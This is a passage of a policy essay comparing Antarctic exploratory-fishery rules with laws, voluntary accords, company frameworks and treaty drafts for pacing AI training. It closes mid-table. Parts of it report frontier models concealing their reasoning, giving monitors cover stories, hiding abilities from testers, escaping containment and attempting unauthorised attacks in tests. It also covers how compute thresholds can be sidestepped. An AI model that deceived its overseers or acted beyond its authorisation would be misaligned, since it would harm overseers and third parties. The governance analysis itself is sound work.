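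The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate the model, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that it can bring in independent experts and obtain source code. Under Article 93, it can request mitigation measures if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

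These are strong powers, but the burden of proof is the reverse of an exploratory fishery's. The AI Act lets a developer scale up until the Commission has grounds to intervene, whereas Measure 21-02 keeps a fishery small until there is enough evidence to assess it.

The Act also leaves much AI training unregulated. It covers models that companies place on the EU market but not models they use for research and development before placing them there, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. It is therefore doubtful that the duty to notify covers a very large model that a company trains and uses only internally. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes, according to the text published by ETO, a technology research group. The Commission may lack the staff to use its powers fully. Lawfare cites an estimate that it will need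 at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

### American laws and the White House Accord

The United States once had a rule closer to CCAMLR's advance notice. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to tell the federal government about planned training runs above 10^26 FLOP and to share their safety test results. President Trump revoked it on taking office in January 2025, as PPC Land recounts in *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that brought back federal review of the most advanced models before release, but made it voluntary.

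Outsiders can't judge how demanding this review is, because the government has kept its framework private, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. In September a group of advocacy organisations asked the president to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). CCAMLR's measures, by contrast, are public, so anyone can compare a season's catch with its limit.

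Two states have passed their own laws. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it, and regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of risks from using models internally. All covered developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

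New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but allows 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature first passed would also have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but lawmakers dropped the ban in negotiations with the governor. The ban was the only part of either law that would have made a developer's next step depend on evidence about risk, although it covered release rather than training.

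Both laws mainly provide information. The reports on internal use are especially valuable because they cover models a company never sells. But the developer chooses its own tests and thresholds, and neither state approves training runs.

The newest American instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of oversight. A company should have controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives all their reports.

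The accord originally had no dates. In December the White House announced deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Due by the end of | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Its own safety-monitoring team, an auditor from outside the company, and a public timetable for technical controls |
| January 2027 | Minimum standards for the controls and, as an aim, a compliance review by independent board members |

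The auditors may start work a month before there are any standards for them to check, and Stan notes that they have no deadline for finishing. The accord also does not require a satisfactory audit before a company starts a larger training run. A company could hire its auditor in December, start its largest run in January and receive the first report after the run is over.

The commitments are voluntary, so for now a company that ignored its auditor would face embarrassment but no penalty under the accord. Trump called them morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. After Measure 51-07 lapsed, krill companies made a comparable promise to spread their catch but didn't keep it. The accord has some advantages over that promise, since it names six companies and sets dates that journalists can check. It also acknowledges that governments may eventually write the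 measures into law.

### Safety frameworks that companies write themselves

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework that ties decisions about a model to test results. The companies revise these frameworks often, so any commitment cited from them needs a date.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, came closer to the exploratory rule than any law does, because it kept a training run from growing much faster than knowledge of its effects. It required the company to test a model for dangerous capabilities at every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If the last tested model had used 10^25 FLOP and the algorithms stayed the same, a new run of 10^26 would have needed testing at 4 × 10^25. The company also promised to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded what the company's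 safeguards could handle.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the promise to pause with weaker terms, arguing that a single careful company would achieve little by stopping while its competitors continued. It now publishes regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, and says it would consider a delay if it were leading the field and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. A krill company that leaves the Peninsula early faces a similar problem, because others catch what it left. If Anthropic is right about the incentives, as it may well be, voluntary limits of this kind can't be expected to hold when they matter most.

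The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the "High" level in any of these, OpenAI needs adequate safeguards before deploying it. At "Critical", the company also needs safeguards during development, and it is supposed to halt further development until it has worked out what they should be. OpenAI may relax its requirements, under some conditions, if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. An internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee can overrule them.

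The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without further precautions. The company runs early-warning tests to leave time to prepare before a model reaches such a level. It then writes a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, which its own governance bodies must approve before the model's release. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the review also covers large-scale internal use.

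These frameworks measure capability directly, so they could identify a small but dangerous model that compute thresholds miss. But they mostly restrict deployment, and they often produce evidence only after the expensive part of training is over. The company also sets the test, runs it and decides what the result means. A toothfish company with the same freedom would count the fish, set its own catch limit and be able to raise it whenever another fleet arrived. Fishery managers would want someone else to check the count, even if the company's scientists were excellent.

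### A draft treaty with a cap at 10^24

The most detailed proposal for a binding cap comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the full text of a treaty that the United States and China would lead. Superintelligence here means AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task.

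The treaty would sort training runs by size:

| Size of the run | Treatment under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approved methods only, written permission from inspectors |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, apart from authorised exceptions |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned, apart from authorised exceptions |

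For a training run in the middle range, the developer would submit an estimate of its size and give a technical body access to all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would be at the site, and either could refuse permission or demand changes. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it saw worrying capabilities.

These runs could use only methods on an approved list. CCAMLR's definition of a new fishery, which covers new gear, has the same purpose. A new training method alone does not trigger any of the laws or voluntary commitments above.

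The cap is low, at about a quarter of the compute used by DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Scher and colleagues argue, as a fisheries manager might, that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous and that setting the cap too high could have enormous consequences. They chose 10^24 as a conservative guess and did not derive it from what researchers need to learn, so in this respect the cap is closer to the Arctic fishing ban than to Measure 21-02. The technical body could authorise larger runs for safety evaluations, medical technology or self-driving vehicles, much as CCAMLR exempts research from some of its closures.

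The restrictions would stay until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, possibly for decades. Possible conditions for lifting them include:

- Researchers have solved alignment problems successfully for years, and experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence.
- Governments have strong controls against misuse and the spread of dangerous models.
- A globally monitored project exists to develop AI with due caution.

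Like Article 6(6), the draft does not specify how much evidence would be enough. A track record on models below the cap might also reveal little about far more capable ones, just as a small catch can leave the size of a stock unknown. This problem is less severe because many existing models are already above the cap and would remain available, so researchers could learn a lot from them before anyone needed to train a larger one.

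The cap would stay in place unless the United States and China agreed to change it permanently. That is a safer default than the krill fishery's, though it would let one government keep the cap even after the other thought there was enough evidence to change it. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the thresholds immediately, but the change would expire after thirty days unless both governments approved it. An emergency cut could therefore lapse because one government wanted a higher cap, as the krill distribution measure did when one member wanted larger limits.

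### Objections to the cap

Many of the objections concern drawbacks that Scher and colleagues accept: the treaty would mean forgoing useful AI capabilities, hurting industry and financial markets, giving up the American lead and risking leaks of sensitive information through inspections. They think a 10% chance of human extinction would justify all this. A reader who puts the chance at one in a million could reasonably reject the treaty. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the size of the risk rather than the treaty's design.

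Scher and colleagues argue against the less drastic option of scaling up now and pausing when danger appears, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous capabilities. They add that once such a model exists, governments would also have to control everyone who can run it, which is much harder than preventing its training. The marbled rockcod fishery at South Georgia, where any limit would have come too late, supports their first point. Their argument supports stopping early, but it does not show that 10^24 is the right limit.

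Critics may also object that the treaty restricts research as well as training. The draft restricts research because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this requirement falls to a third each year, so a fixed compute cap would allow more capable models over time. The research ban might be the hardest part to accept. Governments would track thousands of scientists, and interview some of them, to check that they were not working on forbidden ideas. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but consider them necessary here.

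The monitoring could also help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues answer that superintelligence controlled by a few people would concentrate power far more. They suggest safeguards such as narrow legal powers and transparency. The comparison is fair if superintelligence is close, but if it is many decades away, people would live with the surveillance for a long time to guard against a distant danger.

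The draft also depends on political will that did not exist when MIRI published it. It includes a staged version that starts with transparency measures and builds towards the cap. Public pressure for some kind of agreement has grown since publication. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports the launch of Team Human, a campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down.

### A higher cap and a licence for each model

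In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposed an international cap of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times higher than MIRI's. Governments would keep the cap until they agreed internationally to lift it. He would also require stricter approval for systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. The gap between the two caps shows how little evidence there is for any particular number.

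A licensing system could work without a single cap. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung and colleagues argued for safety standards, registration and reporting requirements, and possibly a requirement that developers of the most capable models hold a licence. A regulator would review a risk assessment, consult outside experts and decide each case. Developers would have to stop if their evidence was poor, but with good evidence they could proceed without waiting for governments to agree on a global condition.

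Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge the risk that large companies would capture the regulator or use licences to keep out smaller rivals. Scher and colleagues object more basically that nobody, including a regulator, yet knows how to align advanced AI. A licence would then certify that a company had followed a procedure without showing that its model was safe. This objection is strongest for superintelligence. For a model slightly larger than the last one, a regulator could at least ask what tests on the earlier model had revealed, and refuse the licence if nobody had done them.

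### The five points compared

| Instrument | Notice before training | Cap | Compulsory data | Independent review | Evidence test for expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAMLR Measure 21-02 (for fishing) | Yes, months ahead | Near the catch that research needs | Yes, or no fishing next season | Scientific Committee | Yes, loosely worded |
| EU AI Act | Sometimes; no waiting period | None | Yes, with fines | Commission may evaluate | No |
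| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No | None | Yes, with penalties | Not required | No |
| White House Accord | No | None | No | Auditor, voluntary | No |
| Company frameworks | No | None fixed | Set by the company | Limited; company decides | Yes, but the company judges |
| MIRI draft | Yes, with code and data | 10^24 FLOP | Yes | American and Chinese inspectors | Yes, undefined |
| Licensing | Yes, if it covers training | None fixed | Yes | Regulator | Case by case |

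The laws in force are strongest on data collection. This is a gain because managers in the early years of Antarctic trawling often lacked even basic catch records. The laws are weakest at controlling expansion. Suppose a Californian company plans to train a model with 10^27 FLOP, ten times as much as its last one, and to sell it in Europe. It must have a published safety framework and notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing the run's size. It can start training the same day. No authority has to ask what the company learned from the previous model, or whether a run three times as large would answer the same questions. By contrast, a CCAMLR member that asked for ten times last year's catch would have to explain to scientists from rival fishing nations why the data justified it.

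The MIRI draft has the opposite weakness. It contains a firm cap and thorough inspection, but no intermediate steps that would allow a slightly larger run after good results. Its precedents for the cap come from arms control, including the 1974 treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons and the 1922 treaty that limited the size of warships. In those cases governments already knew what the weapons could do and wanted fewer or smaller ones. Exploratory fishing rules exist because nobody knows the effects yet, which is closer to the situation of a regulator facing a new kind of AI model. That similarity is a reason to try the fisheries design on AI, but it doesn't show that the design would work as a written rule.

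If a company found a new training method that produced a highly capable model with 10^21 FLOP, the run would be far below the European and Californian thresholds. The Commission could still designate the model if the company put it on the EU market and its capabilities became known. The MIRI draft's list of approved methods would not apply either, because it starts at 10^22 FLOP. Under the treaty, only the restrictions on research could stop the run.

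## How an exploratory rule for AI training would be drafted

An exploratory rule for AI training could copy most of its structure from CCAMLR's Measure 21-02, currently *Mesure de conservation 21-02 (2025) Pêcheries exploratoires* (2025). The definition of "new" needs the most work, because CCAMLR can define a new fishery by its species, gear and numbered area of sea, but AI training has no agreed categories like these.

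The principle behind the rule already has support in the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that developers should improve AI slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up. CCAMLR's preamble states a similar principle, but under it fishing must wait for information rather than risk prevention. In a fishery, good information is nearly enough, because managers can use it to set a safe catch. An AI developer may learn that a model is dangerous and still have no way to control it, so an AI rule has to require safeguards as well as data.

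### Defining "new" by training compute

Compute is the easiest trigger to apply because developers plan it in advance. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds that compute is easy to quantify and detect, and that few companies make the chips.

However, a fixed limit loosens as algorithms improve. If each operation becomes *g* times as effective every year, a cap of *C* FLOP allows effective compute of *C* × *g*^*t* after *t* years. With an assumed threefold gain a year, that amount rises tenfold in about 2.1 years (log 10 divided by log 3).

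Recent estimates of the yearly gain differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) derives a figure of about 3 from the falling price of running open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models that reached the same capability with less training compute. It finds yearly reductions of between 2 and 400 times, with a median of around 10, and calls the method quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* puts the gain at about 60. The last column below shows how far a regulator would have to cut a cap of 10^27 FLOP to keep it equally strict:

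| Estimate | Yearly gain | Time for a fixed cap to loosen tenfold | Equally strict cap after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (median) | 10× | 1 year | 10^25 FLOP |
| MIRI | 60× | 7 months | 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP |

These figures do not all measure the same thing. MIRI's estimate measures how quickly developers catch up with a capability that somebody has already reached, partly by learning from the earlier model, so the gain at the frontier may be smaller. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* supports a severalfold gain each year, possibly tenfold or more, but warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold. It also suggests that most of the gain may come from better data.

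A regulator could lower the cap on a fixed schedule, but algorithmic progress is uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that one change of architecture, from LSTMs (an older kind of neural network) to transformers, accounts for 72% of the measured efficiency gain at 2023 levels of compute, on a logarithmic scale. A schedule based on a threefold gain every year would be too strict in years of slow progress and much too loose in the year of the next such change.

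A compute trigger also does not count the computation a finished model uses to answer a question. As a partial remedy, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests that rules could cover models above 10^26 FLOP of pre-training (the first and usually longest stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data), and models above about 10^24 if later training lets them benefit from long computation when answering. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that compute thresholds are useful as a first screen but cannot govern what happens after training. That seems right, and the draft below uses compute as a first screen.

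### Defining it by what the model can do

A capability trigger addresses the risk more directly. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when developers build AIs above a specified capability level. Better algorithms do not weaken such a trigger, because it applies to any model above that level, however little compute went into it.

Testers need a model to test, but before a run the regulator has only the developer's forecast, and by the time the tests are reliable the developer may have finished training. Testing partly trained versions would help, although later stages can add abilities that those versions lack. Testers also find only the abilities they look for, and a capable model might hide some of them. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, written for Axios in November, Mills (2026)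 reported that, according to people familiar with the most advanced internal models, those models had sometimes concealed their reasoning or given monitors a cover story.

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), recommends that developers compare perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity lies between compute and capability. It falls if a developer uses more compute, better data or a better pre-training algorithm, so a limit based on it would not loosen as data and algorithms improve, the way a FLOP cap does.

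OpenAI published perplexity figures for its own models, on a logarithmic scale. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics appeared below 0.8, and at about 0.76 the models were solving long-open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 that nobody yet has tests for. His proposal is already close to an exploratory rule, since he wants developers to agree on a limit and pass it only after reaching specific safety milestones, such as better tools for monitoring a model's reasoning.

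Mowshowitz (2026), however, objects in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity covers only pre-training, and that scores are hard to compare between companies because they use different data and their models split up text differently. The published curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after the pre-training stage and from the move to reasoning models. Under a trigger based on perplexity alone, GPT-5.2 would have counted as barely new.

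### Defining it by training method

An AI regulator could list training methods that always count as new, just as CCAMLR always treats bottom trawling on the high seas as new. The list could start with training that continues while people use the model. Any other method could count as new until the regulator has evaluation results for it.

This is the only trigger that could apply to a new paradigm before anyone has built a large or capable model with it. But the regulator has to decide how different a method must be to count as new. A large run probably differs from the last one in dozens of small ways, and a rule that treated each difference as a new method would stop ordinary research.

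Developers usually try a change in small runs first, so one solution is to measure the difference there. If the changed method matches the old one with less than a third of the compute, the regulator could treat it as new. But small runs may hide the gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that at 10^16 FLOP a decade of progress could amount to only about a 20-fold gain, against an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for the field. The developer should therefore also describe its method in advance and use only that method, as Measure 21-02 requires for fishing gear.

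### Three hard cases

| Case | Compute trigger | Capability trigger | Method trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small model learns from a larger one's outputs | Misses it, unless the larger model's compute counts too | Works if somebody tests the small model | Misses it, because the method is familiar |
| A developer adds heavy reinforcement learning after pre-training | Works only if the added compute is large | Works if testers return after the last stage | Works for the first such model |
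| A model keeps learning in use | Responds very slowly | Works only with repeated tests | Works before use begins |

The first technique is distillation, in which a developer uses a large "teacher" model to train a small "student". If training the teacher takes 10^27 FLOP and training the student takes 10^24, the student's own run is a thousandth of the size. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that a developer could keep the teacher off the market and sell only the student, but a rule that applies to training would still cover the teacher.

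A student model is harder to classify when its teacher belongs to another company. If the regulator always added the teacher's compute, a university that trained a small chatbot on a public model's answers would count as running a frontier project. It would be better to add the teacher's compute only if nobody has evaluated the teacher. A student of an evaluated teacher still needs a capability test before release, because it may have copied the teacher's skills but not its safeguards.

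In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from rewards. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes that the extra training that lets a model reason for longer can produce a large gain with very little compute. Suppose a developer adds 2 × 10^26 FLOP of reinforcement learning to a model already trained with 10^27. The total rises by only 20%, but the addition might make the model a competent hacker. Perplexity would not reveal the change either. The regulator has to count the compute used in all stages of training and require tests after the last one.

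Continual learning is the worst case for a FLOP count because training never ends. If a deployed model used 10^24 FLOP a day for learning, it would take about five and a half years to go from 10^27 to 3 × 10^27. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) observes that agents that learn continually blur the line between training and use. They can also store intermediate results for other agents to retrieve, so a group of them might improve even if nobody changed the underlying model. Only a permit that expires, like those for South Pacific fisheries, can deal with this.

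### A combined definition

None of the triggers is sufficient alone. CCAMLR joins its tests with "or", and a draft for AI could do the same. A training run would be new if any one of these statements is true:

- Its effective compute, over all stages and including any unevaluated teacher, is more than 10% above that of the developer's last evaluated model.
- A test or the developer's own forecast puts the model above a capability level that the regulator has listed.
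- It uses a listed method, or a method for which the regulator holds no evaluation results.
- The model has gone on learning for 90 days since its last evaluation.

The first test compares each run with the last *evaluated* model, so a developer can't avoid review by scaling up 9% at a time. It also needs a floor, perhaps 10^25 FLOP, or a newcomer's first tiny model would count as new. Effective compute is uncertain (see the estimates above), but a developer's own comparisons between old and new algorithms would measure it better than an industry average.

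The rule compares a developer's new model with that developer's own earlier work. CCAMLR pools the data from all vessels because they fish the same stock, whereas two companies' models could behave differently at the same scale. The drawback is that a company behind the leaders has to work up through model sizes that others have already reached, which would protect the leaders' position.

### The rest of the rule

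| Element | Measure 21-02 | Draft for AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | By 1 June before the season | 90 days before the run, stating its size, method and expected abilities |
| Plan | Scientific Committee writes a Data Collection Plan | Regulator's scientists write an evaluation plan |
| Cap | Not substantially above the catch the plan needs | The smallest run that can answer the plan's questions, and at most three times the last evaluated one |
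| Observers | One on every vessel | Evaluators inside the company, whom the regulator assigns |
| Missing data | No fishing until members submit the data and scientists can review them | No new run, and no wider use of the current model |
| Expansion | Enough information to assess the stock and related species | Complete results, pass marks set in advance and adequate safeguards |

The notice clause should specify what happens if the regulator can't decide. CCAMLR's members still argue about whether fishing is allowed when they haven't reached a decision. Under the draft, a developer could then continue training at the scale and with the methods already evaluated, but could not go beyond them.

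The evaluation plan has to be specific enough for an inspector to spot a gap. *Special Provisions for Community Vessels Fishing in the Area of CCAMLR* (2005), a European law, set a good example by requiring crews of toothfish vessels to record the position and depth at each end of a line, the number of hooks, the type of bait, the number of fish lost at the surface and the phase of the moon. An AI plan could list the exact version tested, the tools and computation available to it, whether safeguards were on, the number of trials and every failure. Measure 21-02 also covers how long effects will take to appear, and an AI plan should do the same, since some problems may emerge only after weeks of use.

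The cap is harder to translate. If the regulator wants to know whether a new method makes models more deceptive, a run a tenth the size of the last one might answer the question. If the developer wants a larger model, no calculation gives the right size, and the threefold limit is a guess. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest instead capping the share of a company's compute that goes into research on improving capabilities, verified by an auditor. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. Their cap would also restrain a company that ran thousands of small experiments, each too small to count as new. But it does not change with evidence about risk, so it would work better alongside an exploratory rule than in place of one.

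Observers are the least controversial part of the draft rule. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes embedded evaluators with nearly the access of an employee, and writes that Anthropic has begun working with some. Anthropic's earlier framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, asked developers to engage at least one independent evaluator. Under the draft, the regulator chooses the evaluator, because a company could choose a lenient one.

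Measure 21-02's penalty for missing data needs to be stronger for AI. A vessel that can't fish next season earns nothing from the fishery, but a developer that has finished a run can profit from the model for months, so the draft also freezes wider use of the model. The draft should also treat false results like missing ones, because CCAMLR's rule did not prevent the untrustworthy reports from the Ross Sea.

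### An invented example

Suppose a developer has a fully evaluated model trained with 10^27 FLOP and wants to train one with 10^28. If each run may use at most three times the compute of the last evaluated one, the developer needs three runs, because two would reach only 9 × 10^27. With a limit of 3.2 times, two would be enough.

Each step takes eight months, including testing and review, and algorithms improve threefold a year. If the rule counted only FLOP, this would happen:

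| Step | Month | FLOP | Effective compute (with the original algorithms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10^27 | 10^27 |
| 1 | 8 | 3 × 10^27 | 6.2 × 10^27 |
| 2 | 16 | 9 × 10^27 | 3.9 × 10^28 |
| 3 | 24 | 10^28 | 9 × 10^28 |

The FLOP count rises tenfold, but effective compute rises ninetyfold. If the limit applied to effective compute, as in the draft definition, effective compute would rise tenfold over the same three steps, and the developer would then need only about 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, barely more than for its first model.

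Before each step, the evaluation plan requires 95% confidence that a particular failure, such as switching off a monitoring tool, happens in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials would be 0.999^*n*. That chance falls to 5% at about 3,000 trials, so the developer needs about that many without a failure.

A good model with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 still has about one chance in four of failing at least once in 3,000 trials, and so failing the test. The plan could allow one failure if it required about 4,700 trials instead, but the regulator has to choose between the two versions before testing starts. A developer that could repeat the 3,000 trials until it got a set with no failures would have a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts, even if its model's true failure rate were 1 in 1,000.

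The trials also have to be independent. If testers reword 30 scenarios a hundred times each, and the model responds the same way to every version of a scenario, they have only 30 independent trials. Finding no failures would then show only that failures are rarer than about 1 in 10. Grading 3,000 trials at half an hour each would take one person about 38 working weeks, although automated graders could do much of this.

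A limit of 1 failure in 1,000 tasks is a modest standard, because a model that does a million tasks a day could meet it and still fail up to 1,000 times a day. Showing that a failure is rarer than 1 in a million takes about three million trials without one. Regulators can't run enough trials to be confident about the most serious failures, so they will probably have to rely on safeguards and on understanding how the model works.

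Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that any evidence could support such decisions today. He argues that nobody knows how to make a compelling case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. He expects that auditors under commercial pressure would approve unconvincing arguments, and companies would continue as before with official approval. He also fears that a rule that stops developers only when danger is near will stop them too late.

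Pass marks set in advance would reduce the room for bargaining, and small steps would limit how far a developer can go before the next review. But the marks cover only the failures that testers know how to count. Someone still has to judge whether the safeguards are adequate, and Westover's objection applies to that judgment. The draft's default at least puts the burden of proof on the developer, which stays at its current scale unless someone can make a convincing case for scaling up.

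### Before training, internal use or release

Most current duties that depend on test results apply around release. An exploratory rule could also apply earlier, but with less evidence:

| When the rule applies | Evidence available | What a refusal can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Results from the previous model and small trials | The model's existence, and so its theft or escape |
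| Before internal use | Tests of the model itself | Harm inside the company, and use of the model to build its successor |
| Before release | The same tests, plus records of internal use | Misuse by customers and the public |

A rule that applied only to release would not cover the most capable models. Mills reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Some employees want future frontier models to stay inside the companies. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Unreleased models have already caused serious incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

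Internal use also affects how soon the next model arrives. Amodei suggests that the law should stop companies, for an initial 60 to 90 days, from using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic will try such a wait for 14 days. The company had also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) and improve its alignment.

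Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much these measures would slow progress. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development:

| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research |
|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait after each model improvement | About 2 months |
| 14 days' wait, throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks |
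| One six-week delay to pre-training | 2 to 3 days, probably a slight underestimate |

The estimates depend on the group's own model of AI progress and are very uncertain. But the comparison makes sense, because researchers can keep improving algorithms with their existing models while they wait to start a training run. Repeated waits before internal use interrupt that work.

Permission before training is still necessary because, if a company's security is poor, a thief can copy a model as soon as it exists, whatever the company has promised about its use. The draft should therefore require permission for the run, based on the last model's results. The company should then be allowed to use the new model only for the evaluation plan until the regulator has reviewed its results. The regulator would decide separately whether to permit its release.

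Amodei also wants the government to be able to block internal training and internal use that pose an unacceptable risk, through a well-defined administrative process. Lifland supports this power but thinks contested judgements are unavoidable, given the state of risk assessment.

The restriction on internal use would need an exception for safety research, since a more capable model may be the best available tool for finding faults in itself or monitoring other models. Companies could exploit this exception because a model that finds errors in training code, for example, helps make the next system both safer and faster to build. Evaluators inside the company could see from the logs what the model did, but they would often have to guess which purpose the work served.

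## Where the comparison between fishing and AI training holds and fails

The case for applying the fisheries design to AI training depends on five premises:

- A limited amount of the activity produces the information that regulators need.
- The trial can do only limited harm.
- Regulators can correct a mistake.
- Outsiders can observe the activity.
- Reviewers can decide while the evidence still applies.

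A well-run exploratory fishery comes close to meeting all five premises. AI training does better than fishing on some and much worse on others. Two of the premises also conflict, because a test that can't harm anyone is often a poor guide to what a model does in real use.

### Predicting a larger model's abilities

A small catch is informative because the fish caught are much like the fish still in the sea. Twice the catch from the same grounds should contain about twice as many tagged fish. But a model trained with ten times the compute may have abilities that the smaller model lacked altogether, so a regulator can't extrapolate from the smaller model's results in the same way.

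Forecasts of ability work fairly well over small increases in compute. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fitted a curve to models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP. The curve predicted the test scores of models with up to 6.7 times that compute to within 3 percentage points on average. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes a method that uses small models to predict whether an ability will have appeared by the time compute is four times larger. Both increases are larger than the threefold step in the draft rule. But the largest models in the first study used about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, one 25,000th of a run of 10^27, so forecasts for runs that large may be less accurate.

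Some abilities are also much harder to forecast than others. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) explains that when an ability appears abruptly, the curve for small models no longer applies to large ones. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks improved predictably with scale. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that training after the pre-training stage can make models with similar training compute perform very differently.

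Lourie and colleagues' own experiments used models with 4 million to 268 million parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns). Even the smallest models' performance at predicting text followed a smooth curve, but only after the researchers had tuned the training settings thoroughly. They could not estimate the curve reliably with 16 combinations of settings at each size, and needed 256 to estimate it accurately. The draft rule would use small runs to judge whether a training method is new, so a developer that tuned those runs badly, by accident or on purpose, could hide how much the method improves a model.

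Lourie and colleagues also rely on evidence that models with equal perplexity have equal abilities if they were pre-trained on the same data. That evidence supports using Pachocki's proposed perplexity limit for one developer with fixed data, but not for comparing companies' models.

### Predicting dangerous behaviour

A forecast of what a model can do does not show what it will do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. Its researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, put eight models through 100 simulated security exercises. They counted how often each model attempted an attack on an outsider that the exercise did not authorise:

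| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted attack |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
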